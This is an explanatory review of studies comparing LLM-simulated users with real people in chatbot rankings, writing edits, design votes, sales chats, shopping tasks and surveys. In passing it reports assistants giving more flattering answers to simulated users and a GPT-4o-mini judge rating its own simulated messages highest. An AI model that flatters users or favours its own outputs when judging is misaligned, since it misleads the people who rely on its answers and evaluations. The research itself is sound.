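Suh and colleagues found that an assistant can learn to please simulated users without pleasing real ones. Running an experiment twice, once with people and once with a language model playing each of them, can help show where simulated users go wrong. Kirk and colleagues did this with 530 people from 52 countries, all of whom had taken part in PRISM two years earlier.

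### Four models, compared blind

The participants compared four versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The first was the ordinary 8B model, and the second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third, a personalized version, was trained on the same choices but also learned ten vectors for each participant, which are placed before the conversation and act like extra words. Its training loss was a weighted average of two DPO losses, one using the participant's own vectors and the other using a generic set. The fourth had no extra training but was given a description of the participant before answering.

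Each participant completed four rounds, talking about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw a response from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had labels such as "Model A", and their positions on the screen were random.

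| Model | Favourite opening response | Rating compared with the ordinary model | Weekly price compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Ordinary with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

This experiment included a model tuned on people's pooled preferences, a control that FSPO's human trial lacked. Both the pooled model and the personally tuned one clearly beat the ordinary model, but most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The personal model scored only about 1.5 rating points higher than the pooled one and won about 51% of their head-to-head comparisons. The difference in how often participants ranked each one first could easily be due to chance.

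Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalized. If people returned to the topics they had discussed two years earlier, a model that had learned what people like on each topic would suit them even without information about who they were.

Some of the tuned models' advantage also came from writing longer responses. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the one with a description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After an adjustment for length, the pooled model's first responses had no advantage over the ordinary model's, while the personal model's odds were still 1.14 times as high. Both tuned models kept a small advantage in the rankings made after the full conversations.

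### GPT-4o in each participant's place

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their PRISM profile, which included what they had written about their values and how an AI model should behave. The profiles were two years old, but this probably had little effect on the simulation. When participants saw their old statements about AI behaviour again, 92% agreed that these still described what they wanted.

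The simulation had two main conditions. In the first, GPT-4o read the four conversations the real participant had held and ranked the models as that participant would. In the second, it received the same topic instruction as the participant, held its own conversations with all four models for the same number of turns, and then ranked them. The second condition is closer to how researchers use simulated users, because there are usually no human conversations to read. It is also harder, since the simulated user may talk about different things and get different responses.

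Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the measure that search researchers use to compare rankings of systems. Suppose a participant ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and the simulated user ranks them X, W, Z, Y. Four models make six pairs. Both rankings place W and X above Y and Z, so four pairs are in the same order. The rankings disagree about W and X, and about Y and Z, so tau, the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, is

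τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. In this example the simulated user gets most of the ranking right but names the wrong favourite, so reporting the share of correct favourites is also useful.

### Accuracy for individuals

The table covers 1,855 rounds by 497 participants. The two rows marked as estimates are simple calculations from the models' win rates among people, added here for comparison.

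| Source of the predicted ranking | Average tau | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| A different participant, chosen at random (estimate) | 0.04 | 26% |
| The average human ranking, used for everyone (estimate) | 0.18 | 31% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

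The last row shows human self-consistency, the ceiling for this comparison. Participants ranked the models and also rated them from 0 to 100, and their top-ranked model was often not the one they rated highest. GPT-4o's improvement over guessing, which would score 25%, was about a third of the improvement at the ceiling when it read the real conversations, and about a sixth when it held its own conversations.

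The estimates make these results look weaker still. If p is the share of people who prefer the first model of a pair to the second, then using one fixed order for everyone adds 2p − 1 to tau for that pair. Averaging over the six pairs gives a tau of 0.18. A researcher who knew the average human ranking and ignored individual differences would have beaten the second condition on tau and come close to the first. That researcher would need human data, which GPT-4o did not have, to know the average ranking.

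GPT-4o found the participant's favourite noticeably more often when it was given the real conversations. These included any vague or unhelpful answers, and GPT-4o might have ranked the models that gave them low for anyone, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it picked up on that participant's preferences. Having GPT-4o rank the same conversations with a different participant's profile would show how much the right profile contributed.

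The ceiling of 0.57 is also too high for the second condition. The participants rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes, while GPT-4o's rankings came from different conversations. People might be much less consistent if they had to talk with all four models again. Every participant ranked the same four models in four rounds without knowing which was which, so comparing each person's rankings across rounds would show how stable their preferences are when the conversation changes, and would give a fairer ceiling.

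### Accuracy for the group

The simulation closely reproduced the group's overall preferences. Kirk and colleagues used the rankings to estimate each model's probability of coming first. The estimates from simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. The typical error was about one percentage point.

These correlations rest on only four models, though, and the models fall into two clear groups. A random ranking would place the two tuned models above the other two one time in six. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked all four models in the same order as people did, but it swapped the two tuned models when it read the real conversations. The swap is a small error, because people barely distinguished between those two models. But a developer choosing between two good methods needs to know which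 one people prefer, and a simulation can't settle that if its two conditions produce different rankings.

As with the bakers' 60–40 split, the totals can be right while the individual choices are wrong. A simulation that gave every participant's ranking to somebody else would have perfect totals but an average tau of about 0.04. A simulated population can therefore be useful for comparing models that serve everyone, even if it is nearly useless for testing whether a model has adapted to one person.

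Shared tastes probably also helped the totals agree. People and simulated users preferred longer answers to about the same degree, and both rewarded answers that were specific, opinionated or flattering. Ranking the models by average response length in characters gives the same order as the human ranking, apart from a tie between the two tuned models. The simulation might do worse on a set of models where the ones with the longest answers were not the most popular.

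### The advantage of being first

GPT-4o also favoured whichever conversation came first in its instructions. The order was random, so the top-ranked model should have appeared in each position about 25% of the time.

| Position of the model | Ranked best by people | Ranked best by GPT-4o reading the real conversations | Ranked best by GPT-4o after its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
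| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The instructions had told GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking. People slightly preferred the last position, on the right of the screen, but the effect was far smaller than the sixfold difference in the second condition.

Because the order was random, each model benefited from being first about as often as it suffered from being last. The bias mostly cancelled out in the totals, but individual rankings were still wrong. With a fixed order, the bias would have distorted the totals too, and the model listed first might have won regardless of its answers. This is a concern for DnD, whose three actions may have had a fixed order.

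Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for each ranking several times, with the conversations in different orders. Four orders are enough to put every conversation in every position once, and averaging the results would probably make the individual rankings more accurate. This extends the check that Singh and colleagues used for pairs, but it requires four times as many rankings.

### How the simulated conversations differed

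Simulated users tended to bring up safe, familiar subjects such as remote work, work-life balance and universal basic income. Only real people started conversations about abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. They also discussed recent events that GPT-4o couldn't have known about. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training data, its cut-off date and the safety training that makes models avoid raising sensitive topics.

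The simulated users also resembled one another more than the people did. Kirk and colleagues measured the similarity between messages from every pair of users on the same topic. For each topic, more than 90% of simulated pairs exceeded a level of similarity that fewer than 10% of human pairs exceeded. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most but the simulated ones remained similar. A developer who tested a support chatbot on the simulated users would miss many of the problems that people bring to it.

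GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or readily agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-4o was told to write casual messages of at most 50 words, but its messages were still more polished and wordy than those from real people. Because a model did the scoring, some caution about the exact numbers is reasonable, but the gap in naturalness is too large to be an artifact of the scale.

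The assistants responded to simulated users with more specific, opinionated and flattering answers than they gave real people. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore be testing behaviour that real users don't see, even if the simulated users judged it perfectly.

The difference grew over several turns. In human conversations, when the user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering in its next turn, and vice versa. In simulated conversations, the assistant became less flattering after the user became more so. Friendliness also built up between people and assistants, but not in the simulation, where users were very friendly from the start regardless of what the assistant did. Someone who used these simulated users to test whether flattery escalates between an assistant and its user could wrongly conclude that the assistant corrects itself.

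The choice of topic doesn't explain the low accuracy of the rankings. In a third condition, GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message but still identified the favourite only about 32% of the time, and this time it put the two untuned models in the wrong order.

### Simulators trained on real users

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that giving GPT-4o a written profile is a common but fairly naive way to simulate someone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody had trained it to play users. Newer models might do better, although Suh and colleagues got no clear benefit from a larger model for role-play. A more promising approach is to train a model on what real users have written.

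In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to predict how people respond to news, books, personal problems, political articles, emails and chatbots. A model that only learns to imitate a user's messages may pick up that they like emojis but miss that they oppose a policy. The researchers therefore also trained HumanLM to describe the user's state of mind, including their beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating. A judge model compared these descriptions and the simulated responses with what the person actually wrote, and rewarded the closest matches.

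On a test built from six public collections, HumanLM's responses scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with real users' responses, compared with 9.5 for the same model before training. That is a clear improvement, but the score is still low. Wu and colleagues point out that a perfect score is impossible because the same user might not respond the same way twice. Without a measure of how consistently people respond, it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remains.

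In another test of HumanLM, 111 people answered open-ended questions about themselves and then wrote a response to a Reddit post. Each person scored how similar three simulated responses were to their own. HumanLM's response was the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for a model trained only to match whole responses. The paper gives both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share of people who found HumanLM's response very similar to theirs, so the comparison between models is safer to rely on.

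This is good evidence because the people being simulated did the judging. But they judged written responses, and a simulator could express someone's opinion of a family quarrel well and still fail to predict which of four chatbots that person would like.

Other researchers train simulators to sound like a real user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator when a judge model can't easily tell its message from the real user's, given that user's history. They argue that this works better than rewarding a match with one particular message, since a person could have said many things. Ordinary chat logs don't record why a user sent each message. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds conversations in which real users explained this, and how they felt about the assistant's responses.

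Both methods address the unnatural messages in Kirk and colleagues' simulation. They may improve the rankings less, because a simulated ranking has to match the one the user actually gave, not just be one the user might well have given.

### The case for base models

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that researchers have been using the wrong kind of model to simulate users. A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to be helpful, safe and polite. Kang regards a base model as a mixture of the voices in its training data. In this view, assistant training suppresses most of those voices, and telling the assistant to play a user produces an assistant's idea of how a user ought to behave.

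One of Kang's examples closely resembles what Kirk and colleagues observed. In a travel-planning task, the user had a private list of wishes and the conversation opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The person and the base model both said they were doing well and thanked the other speaker. The assistant model immediately asked for recommendations and mentioned outdoor seating and COVID safety from its list. Across several model families, the assistant models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

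Kang also measured how well each model predicts human messages, using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next piece of text. On Reddit conversations, assistant and reasoning training raised the perplexity of one Qwen model from about 13 to 86. For a Mistral model it rose only from about 11 to 13, so the size of the increase depends a lot on the training. The test favours base models, since they were trained to predict text like this, and some of the conversations may have been in their training data.

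The surveys provide a more independent test. Kang had base models write thousands of life stories in response to "Tell me about yourself", then asked each character about their age, education and other traits. Kang matched the characters to real respondents in Pew Research Center surveys and had the model answer the survey after reading each life story. The table shows the average distance between simulated and human answers on one survey about food and medicine, where lower is better. The distance between two random halves of the human respondents was 0.057.

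| Version of Llama 3 70B | Short biography | List of questions and answers | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Assistant | 0.462 | 0.422 | 0.413 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the life story. Using the base version nearly halved the distance, while replacing the short biography with a life story reduced the base model's distance by only about 0.03. With Mixtral, another base model, the short biography did better than the life story on two of the three surveys.

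Kang later simulated Democrats and Republicans using longer life stories in interview form. One measure was the gap between the two groups' ratings of Democrats on traits such as honesty and intelligence. For comparison, GPT-4o answered as the same kind of character after other models had analysed the character's life story. The spread in the table is the standard deviation implied by Kang's figures.

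| | Gap between the groups | Spread of answers within a group | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 0.74 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.155 |
| Mistral Small, base version | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.080 |

GPT-4o came closer to the size of the human gap, but its answers varied only about half as much as people's. Kirk and colleagues found the same lack of variety in its conversations. The base model's answers varied too much and showed too small a gap, but their overall distribution was closer to the human one.

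All of these survey results describe groups. Kang matched characters to respondents by demographic traits, so nobody could check whether a character gave the same answers as one particular person. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o already did well for the group but lacked accuracy for individuals. Kang's results therefore support using base models where variety matters, such as in opening messages or opinion surveys, but they do not show whether a base model could predict which chatbot a given participant liked best.

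Kirk and colleagues released the human and simulated data together, so other researchers can give the same 1,855 sets of conversations to a trained simulator and a base model and see whether either gets closer to 68.8% than GPT-4o did. A base model has no training in following instructions, so getting a usable ranking from it would take some care. For conversations, Kang has the base model write several possible messages and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. That would work less well for rankings, because the assistant model's own preferences would influence the result.

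## Simulated and real participants in writing, design and shopping tasks

Kirk and colleagues had people rank chatbots, but an edit, a click or a refusal to buy also shows what someone wants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested whether a writing assistant could learn a person's style from that person's edits to its drafts, first with simulated editors and then with people.

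### Editing a summary for children

The assistant summarises a Wikipedia article, and the editor revises the summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching TV. The assistant scores better when the editor changes less. Gröner and Chiou compared three versions of the assistant. The baseline does not use the edits. In-context learning shows the model the last five summaries before and after editing. Rolling preferences keeps a list of what the editor seems to like and updates it after each edit.

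In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote the summaries, inferred the preferences and played the editors. Each version ran 12 times, covering four audiences and 20 articles per run. Both learning versions beat the baseline after one edit, then stopped improving. They made little difference for managers and chief executives, because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries already matched the preferences it attributed to such readers.

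The human experiment used ten of the articles and two audiences, children and managers. Over half of the recruits don't appear in the main results:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Recruited | 76 |
| Completed the study | 64 |
| Took at least five minutes | 46 |
| Changed the first summary | 30 |

This left nine people with the baseline, 13 with in-context learning and eight with rolling preferences. The first two groups showed no detectable improvement between the first summary and the last. The rolling preferences group improved, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result because everyone in that group seemed to be cutting sentences and rephrasing almost nothing. They conclude that neither learning method was worth using, the opposite of what the simulation had shown.

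That conclusion is a little too strong. A study with groups this small could easily fail to detect a real benefit, and the researchers had to set aside the one improvement they found. A safer conclusion is that the large, immediate benefit in the simulation did not clearly appear with people.

The last exclusion needs care because it depends on the behaviour that the study measures. An unedited summary gets a perfect score whether the editor liked it or didn't bother to change it, so removing people who left the first summary unedited lowers the first score and makes later improvement easier to find. Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with those 16 people included, and again only rolling preferences improved.

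The exclusions affected the rolling preferences group most. Its pages loaded more slowly because the assistant needed an extra step to update its list. The wait may have tired people out or driven away the more conscientious ones, leaving those who wanted to finish quickly. People in the baseline group edited as much at the end as at the start, so the length of the task alone probably doesn't explain the shortcuts. A simulated editor doesn't get tired of waiting, so the simulation didn't show that a slower method might get worse edits.

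People and GPT-4o also edited differently. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did. GPT-4o used simpler language and a more exaggerated, more consistent style. One participant, revising a summary about an emoji-only chat app, called the app "silly and fun" and added 13 emojis. Others only shortened the text. In one case, the assistant detected that the user had shortened a summary, but its later summaries didn't get shorter.

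GPT-4o also edited too much, so Gröner and Chiou had to make it first decide whether a summary needed any changes. Without that step, it changed "awesome explorers of the digital world" in a greeting to "little adventurers of the digital playground". The assistant could pick up this style after one example partly because the same model played both user and assistant. This is similar to the problem of model judges favouring models like themselves.

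Even real people's edits only roughly reflect what they think. Participants rated each summary before editing it, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with how little they changed it.

### Votes that are too even or all the same

The design study, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used a simpler choice, similar to the picks in DnD. It collected 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online user research platform. Across 78 tasks, 2,073 people chose their favourite among designs such as app screens, layouts, illustrations or alternative wordings. The study then gave GPT-4.1 the same images and instructions, along with a description of the audience.

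The most popular design was the same for people and GPT-4.1 in 53% of tasks. Random guessing would match about half the time with two designs and a third of the time with three. The distribution of votes differed significantly between people and GPT-4.1 in 44% of tasks. The other 56% aren't necessarily all good matches, because a typical test had only about 70 participants, too few to reveal a small difference.

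The simulated votes were usually split more evenly than people's. The study measured evenness by entropy, rescaled to run from 0 (everyone chose the same design) to 1 (an even split). The table also shows what split between two designs would give each value.

| | People | GPT-4.1 answering for the whole audience | GPT-4.1 playing one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evenness of votes | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
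| Equivalent split between two designs | 72/28 | 65/35 | 95/5 |
| Tasks where votes differed significantly from people's | – | 44% | 91% |

The last two columns come from the same model, so how it is prompted makes a large difference. In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 wrote the answers of 20 audience members at once. Twenty matching answers wouldn't look like survey results, so the model tends to vary them. The variety probably reflects the general fact that people disagree, rather than which person would like which design.

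When GPT-4.1 simulates each person separately, it can't balance one person's answer against another's. It is given the same images each time, so if the profile rarely changes which design it picks, nearly all the simulated people vote for the same one.

Even a sensible predictor can produce this second pattern. Suppose again that 60 of 100 bakers prefer the short answer, and nothing in their profiles shows which 60. Predicting "short" for every baker is right 60% of the time, the best possible rate, but gives a total of 100–0 instead of 60–40. Assigning "short" to 60 bakers at random gives the right total but is right only 52% of the time. A simulator can do well on both individual choices and the total only if the profiles help tell the bakers apart.

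In a few tasks, GPT-4.1 gave every vote to one design even when it answered for the whole audience, while people were evenly divided. The study doesn't explain these cases. One design may have followed standard advice so clearly, with a larger button or plainer wording, that the model chose it every time despite its tendency to vary the answers. The simulation would then leave out people who found the other design warmer or more familiar.

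The detailed profiles hardly mattered. With a generic audience, the votes differed from people's in 46% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 matched the most popular design in 65% of tasks, and its votes differed significantly in 38%. The study reports no improvement because the changes weren't statistically significant, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain.

GPT often gave generic reasons for its choices, such as praising the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design. Some people said they disliked all of the options, but GPT never did. A forced choice hides that reaction, but here GPT didn't express it even when it could explain its choices.

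*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), by the same researchers, studied a task that depends less on taste. It compared where people and GPT-4.1 would first click on a picture of a website, app or diagram to get something done. The 12 tests had 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, and the clicks differed significantly in 53% of the tasks. Each test had about four times as many participants as the design preference tests and could detect smaller differences, so this result doesn't show that clicks are harder to simulate than design preferences. Again, neither personas nor a reasoning model helped much.

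Kuric and colleagues all work for the research arm of UXtweak, which sells tools for testing designs with real people. This gives them a commercial interest in the result, but their material came from organisations' ordinary work, not from tasks designed to make GPT fail.

### Customers who don't buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people who, unlike people voting for a design, were deciding whether to spend money. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service where an AI sales agent chats with parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

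Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, Chen gave a Claude model the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and the model wrote the parent's next message. Another model call sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. Both messages followed the same conversation, so Chen could compare them directly.

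The simulated messages scored 0.40 too high on average for parents who never bought, and only 0.09 too high for those who did. The table shows the percentage of messages in two of the stages:

| | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Considering | 21.9 | 40.1 | 33.7 | 46.6 |

One real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked "How much?" Another real parent complained of a headache, while the simulated one decided to look into the service. But the simulation did not produce false sales, as 4.3% of non-buyers' messages were in the deciding stage in both the real and simulated conversations.

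The simulation matched buyers better than non-buyers, but it didn't follow the buyers' path to a decision very closely. Simulated buyers were too keen early on (by 0.20) and in the middle (by 0.28), then not keen enough near the end (by 0.20). They also spent too many messages considering. Chen describes the buyers as almost exactly reproduced, but the average error is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

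Telling the simulator that parents may be bored, busy or impatient reduced the average error across all parents from +0.24 to −0.04. But non-buyers were still too keen, by 0.10, and buyers were now too reluctant, by 0.19. The gap between the two groups' errors hardly changed, going from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator could now imitate a lack of interest but couldn't predict which parents would show it.

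Some of that gap would remain even with a perfect simulator. Suppose two parents have the same profile and have had the same conversation so far, but one then asks how to pay and the other writes "Busy" and leaves. A simulator with no other information can at best produce each reply half the time. It will therefore seem too willing to buy when compared with the parent who leaves, and not willing enough when compared with the one who pays.

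A simulator therefore can't reach Chen's target of no gap unless the conversation or profile reveals what the parent privately wants. As with the novels in LIFECHOICE, a fairer target would be how well people do with the same information. The original simulator made simulated parents too enthusiastic on average, which is a clearer fault because missing information wouldn't cause it.

Simulated parents considered the purchase more often than real parents did, and the gap was largest after a sales pitch. Real parents were considering the purchase in 45% of their replies to a pitch, and simulated parents in 75%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who trained a sales agent on these simulated parents would reward it for pitching, although real parents respond to pitches much less.

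The gap between buyers and non-buyers was about the same when a DeepSeek model played the parents, and slightly larger when a DeepSeek model sorted the messages. No person checked the sorting, though, and the results come from one service in one country. Despite the title, the experiment doesn't test whether simulated customers walk away. It compares messages only at points where the real parent wrote one, so it leaves out the moments when a parent left without replying.

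### An active user who likes everything

Chen's simulator had to estimate how willing a customer was. Other simulators receive such traits as instructions, but an instruction about one trait can change another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in two simulators for testing recommendation systems, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*. Each simulated user has tastes, which should determine their choices, and an activity level, which should affect only how long they browse.

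The users saw 20 films or CDs, four to a page, and decided after each page whether to continue. Kim and colleagues put the items that a recommendation model thought most suitable first and filled the rest of the list with unsuitable ones. They then raised some users' activity from low to high without changing their tastes. These are Agent4Rec's results for films, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users:

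| Suitable films in the list | Pages viewed, low activity | Pages viewed, high activity | Satisfaction, low activity | Satisfaction, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| 5 of 20 | 1.01 | 4.14 | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.06 | 6.51 |

Some increase in the first row is reasonable, because an active user finds more of the good films. In the last row, satisfaction more than doubles, which is harder to defend because both suitable films are on the first page and further browsing turns up only unsuitable ones. Active users also chose films that matched their profiles less well than those less active users chose from the same pages. Changing how closely users followed other people's ratings, or how varied their tastes were, affected satisfaction far less.

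Real users don't seem to behave this way. In MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, more active users tend to give lower ratings (Kendall's tau of −0.37). The same tendency is very weak for CDs (−0.07). These figures compare different people, so they can't show that someone who became more active would also become stricter. For instance, active users may have already seen their favourites. But the figures don't support a simulator in which activity makes people easier to please.

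A benchmark could rank the lists correctly if every system were tested on the same users, because better lists scored higher within each activity level. But if one system's users were more active, it could win with much worse recommendations. A list with two suitable films scored 6.51 with active users, while a list with ten scored 3.18 with less active ones.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the simulator whether each page matched the kinds of films or CDs the user had liked. They also added rules, such as one to leave after two poor pages in a row. Active users then browsed fewer bad pages, though partly because the rules required it. GPT-4o rated the new behaviour as more human-like for both simulators, but no people compared it with their own behaviour.

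In datasets with long profiles, such as PERSONA with its 33 attributes, a detail that should affect only a user's tone or patience could change which answer the model picks for them.

### Customers whom the simulation doesn't resemble

Researchers have mostly tested whether customer service agents complete a request, not whether the customer likes it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent serves shoppers at an online store. A shopper might want to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes in the store's database and gives the customer the required information.

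The shopping results measure task success rather than preference, because the shoppers follow assigned instructions and are not asked what they would have chosen themselves. But the results still show whose way of talking a simulated user represents. If the simulated users in a preference dataset all write like one group of people, the assistant's replies and the options they choose among may differ from what other groups would get.

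The choice of model to play the customer already changes the score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shopping tasks three times with each simulated customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A developer could mistake the nine-point difference between the two Claude models for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data.

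For the human comparison, the researchers picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave four to each participant. They recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, which differed by country and, in the United States, by age and dialect. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants and 50% with simulated customers. This overall gap is only 4.8 points because the gaps at different levels of difficulty partly cancelled out. The size of the gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent always failed with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of people.

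Part of that gap probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with simulated customers and used the same results both to define its difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rate. A task that failed all five times may have done so partly by chance, and would then sometimes succeed in new runs with the same simulated customer. Calculating the simulated success rate from new runs would make the comparison fairer.

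The sorting can't easily explain the differences between groups, because all of them drew from the same tasks:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
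| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation's 50% success rate is almost the same as the rate for speakers of Standard American English. Someone who tested the agent only on simulated customers would miss that it served speakers of African American Vernacular English much worse. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the latter group had only 22 people.

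Dialect may not be the only reason, because the Standard American English group identified as White and the other group as Black, and the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them. The comparison between countries is even weaker. The agent's success did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the younger groups, though the simulation matched young Indian participants less closely than young speakers of Standard American English (gaps of 18.9 and 13.0 points).

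Simulated customers were more polite than people in every group. They used words such as "please" or "sorry" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. They also made fewer mistakes. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures when the customer was a person and 40% when it was simulated. An agent that can't recover from a customer's misunderstanding will therefore look better in simulation than it should.

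Asking the simulated customers to be less polite made them more like African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian and Kenyan participants, but less like Standard American English speakers and Nigerian participants. Giving them a typical name and a city in the participants' country improved the match for India, made little difference for Nigeria and worsened the match for Kenya. A single instruction can improve the average match while making the simulation less like some of the people it is supposed to represent.

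A larger study shows why task success can't be used as a measure of preference. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 of τ-Bench's shopping and airline tasks with an agent, then tested 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. But people considered 70.6% of the conversations officially scored as failures successful, and a third of those scored as successes only partly successful or worse. Some people may have been satisfied when the agent correctly explained that the rules didn't allow their request.

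When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations from the customer's point of view, it scored the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. Four models trained specifically to imitate people, including a version of HumanLM, behaved no more like the real customers than the best general models did. Zhou and colleagues think these smaller models had trouble following the complicated instructions.

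Training on the same kind of conversation may work better. For *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues trained small models on about 88,000 real technical support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen of their colleagues compared whole conversations without knowing which were real. They judged those from one small Qwen model almost as realistic as the real ones, and those from GPT-4o-mini the least realistic. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it gave its own simulated customer messages the highest marks. The colleagues judged how real and coherent the customers sounded, but not whether they would make the same decisions as real customers.

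## Using human samples to check and correct simulated choices

Most of these experiments used people's choices only to measure the simulation's error, but a small set of human choices can also help improve the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to combine people with simulated participants. Researchers can check a simulator against people in one study and then rely on it in others. They can use it to decide what is worth testing on people. Or they can collect some human answers alongside the simulated ones and correct the result statistically.

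### Checking the simulator and then relying on it

Hullman and colleagues call the first approach "validate-then-simulate". Its best evidence comes from digital twins, which are simulated users each built from a large amount of information about one real person. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from long interviews. The twins predicted those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions. By the same measure, these twins reached 88% on a pricing study and experiments from behavioural economics.

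Both figures divide the twins' accuracy by human self-consistency. That is fair to the twins, since nobody can predict a person who changes their mind, but it makes 88% sound closer to perfect than it is:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | As a share of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 72% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% | 88% |
| The same people, asked again | 81.7% | 100% |

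Guessing scores so well because a numerical answer earns partial credit for being close. The twins scored a little over halfway between guessing and the people's own consistency. Some of their improvement over guessing may come from knowing how people usually answer, which requires no information about the individual.

The average also hides some large errors. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In another experiment, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and the number influenced their estimates. The number had no effect on the twins, because nearly 99% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

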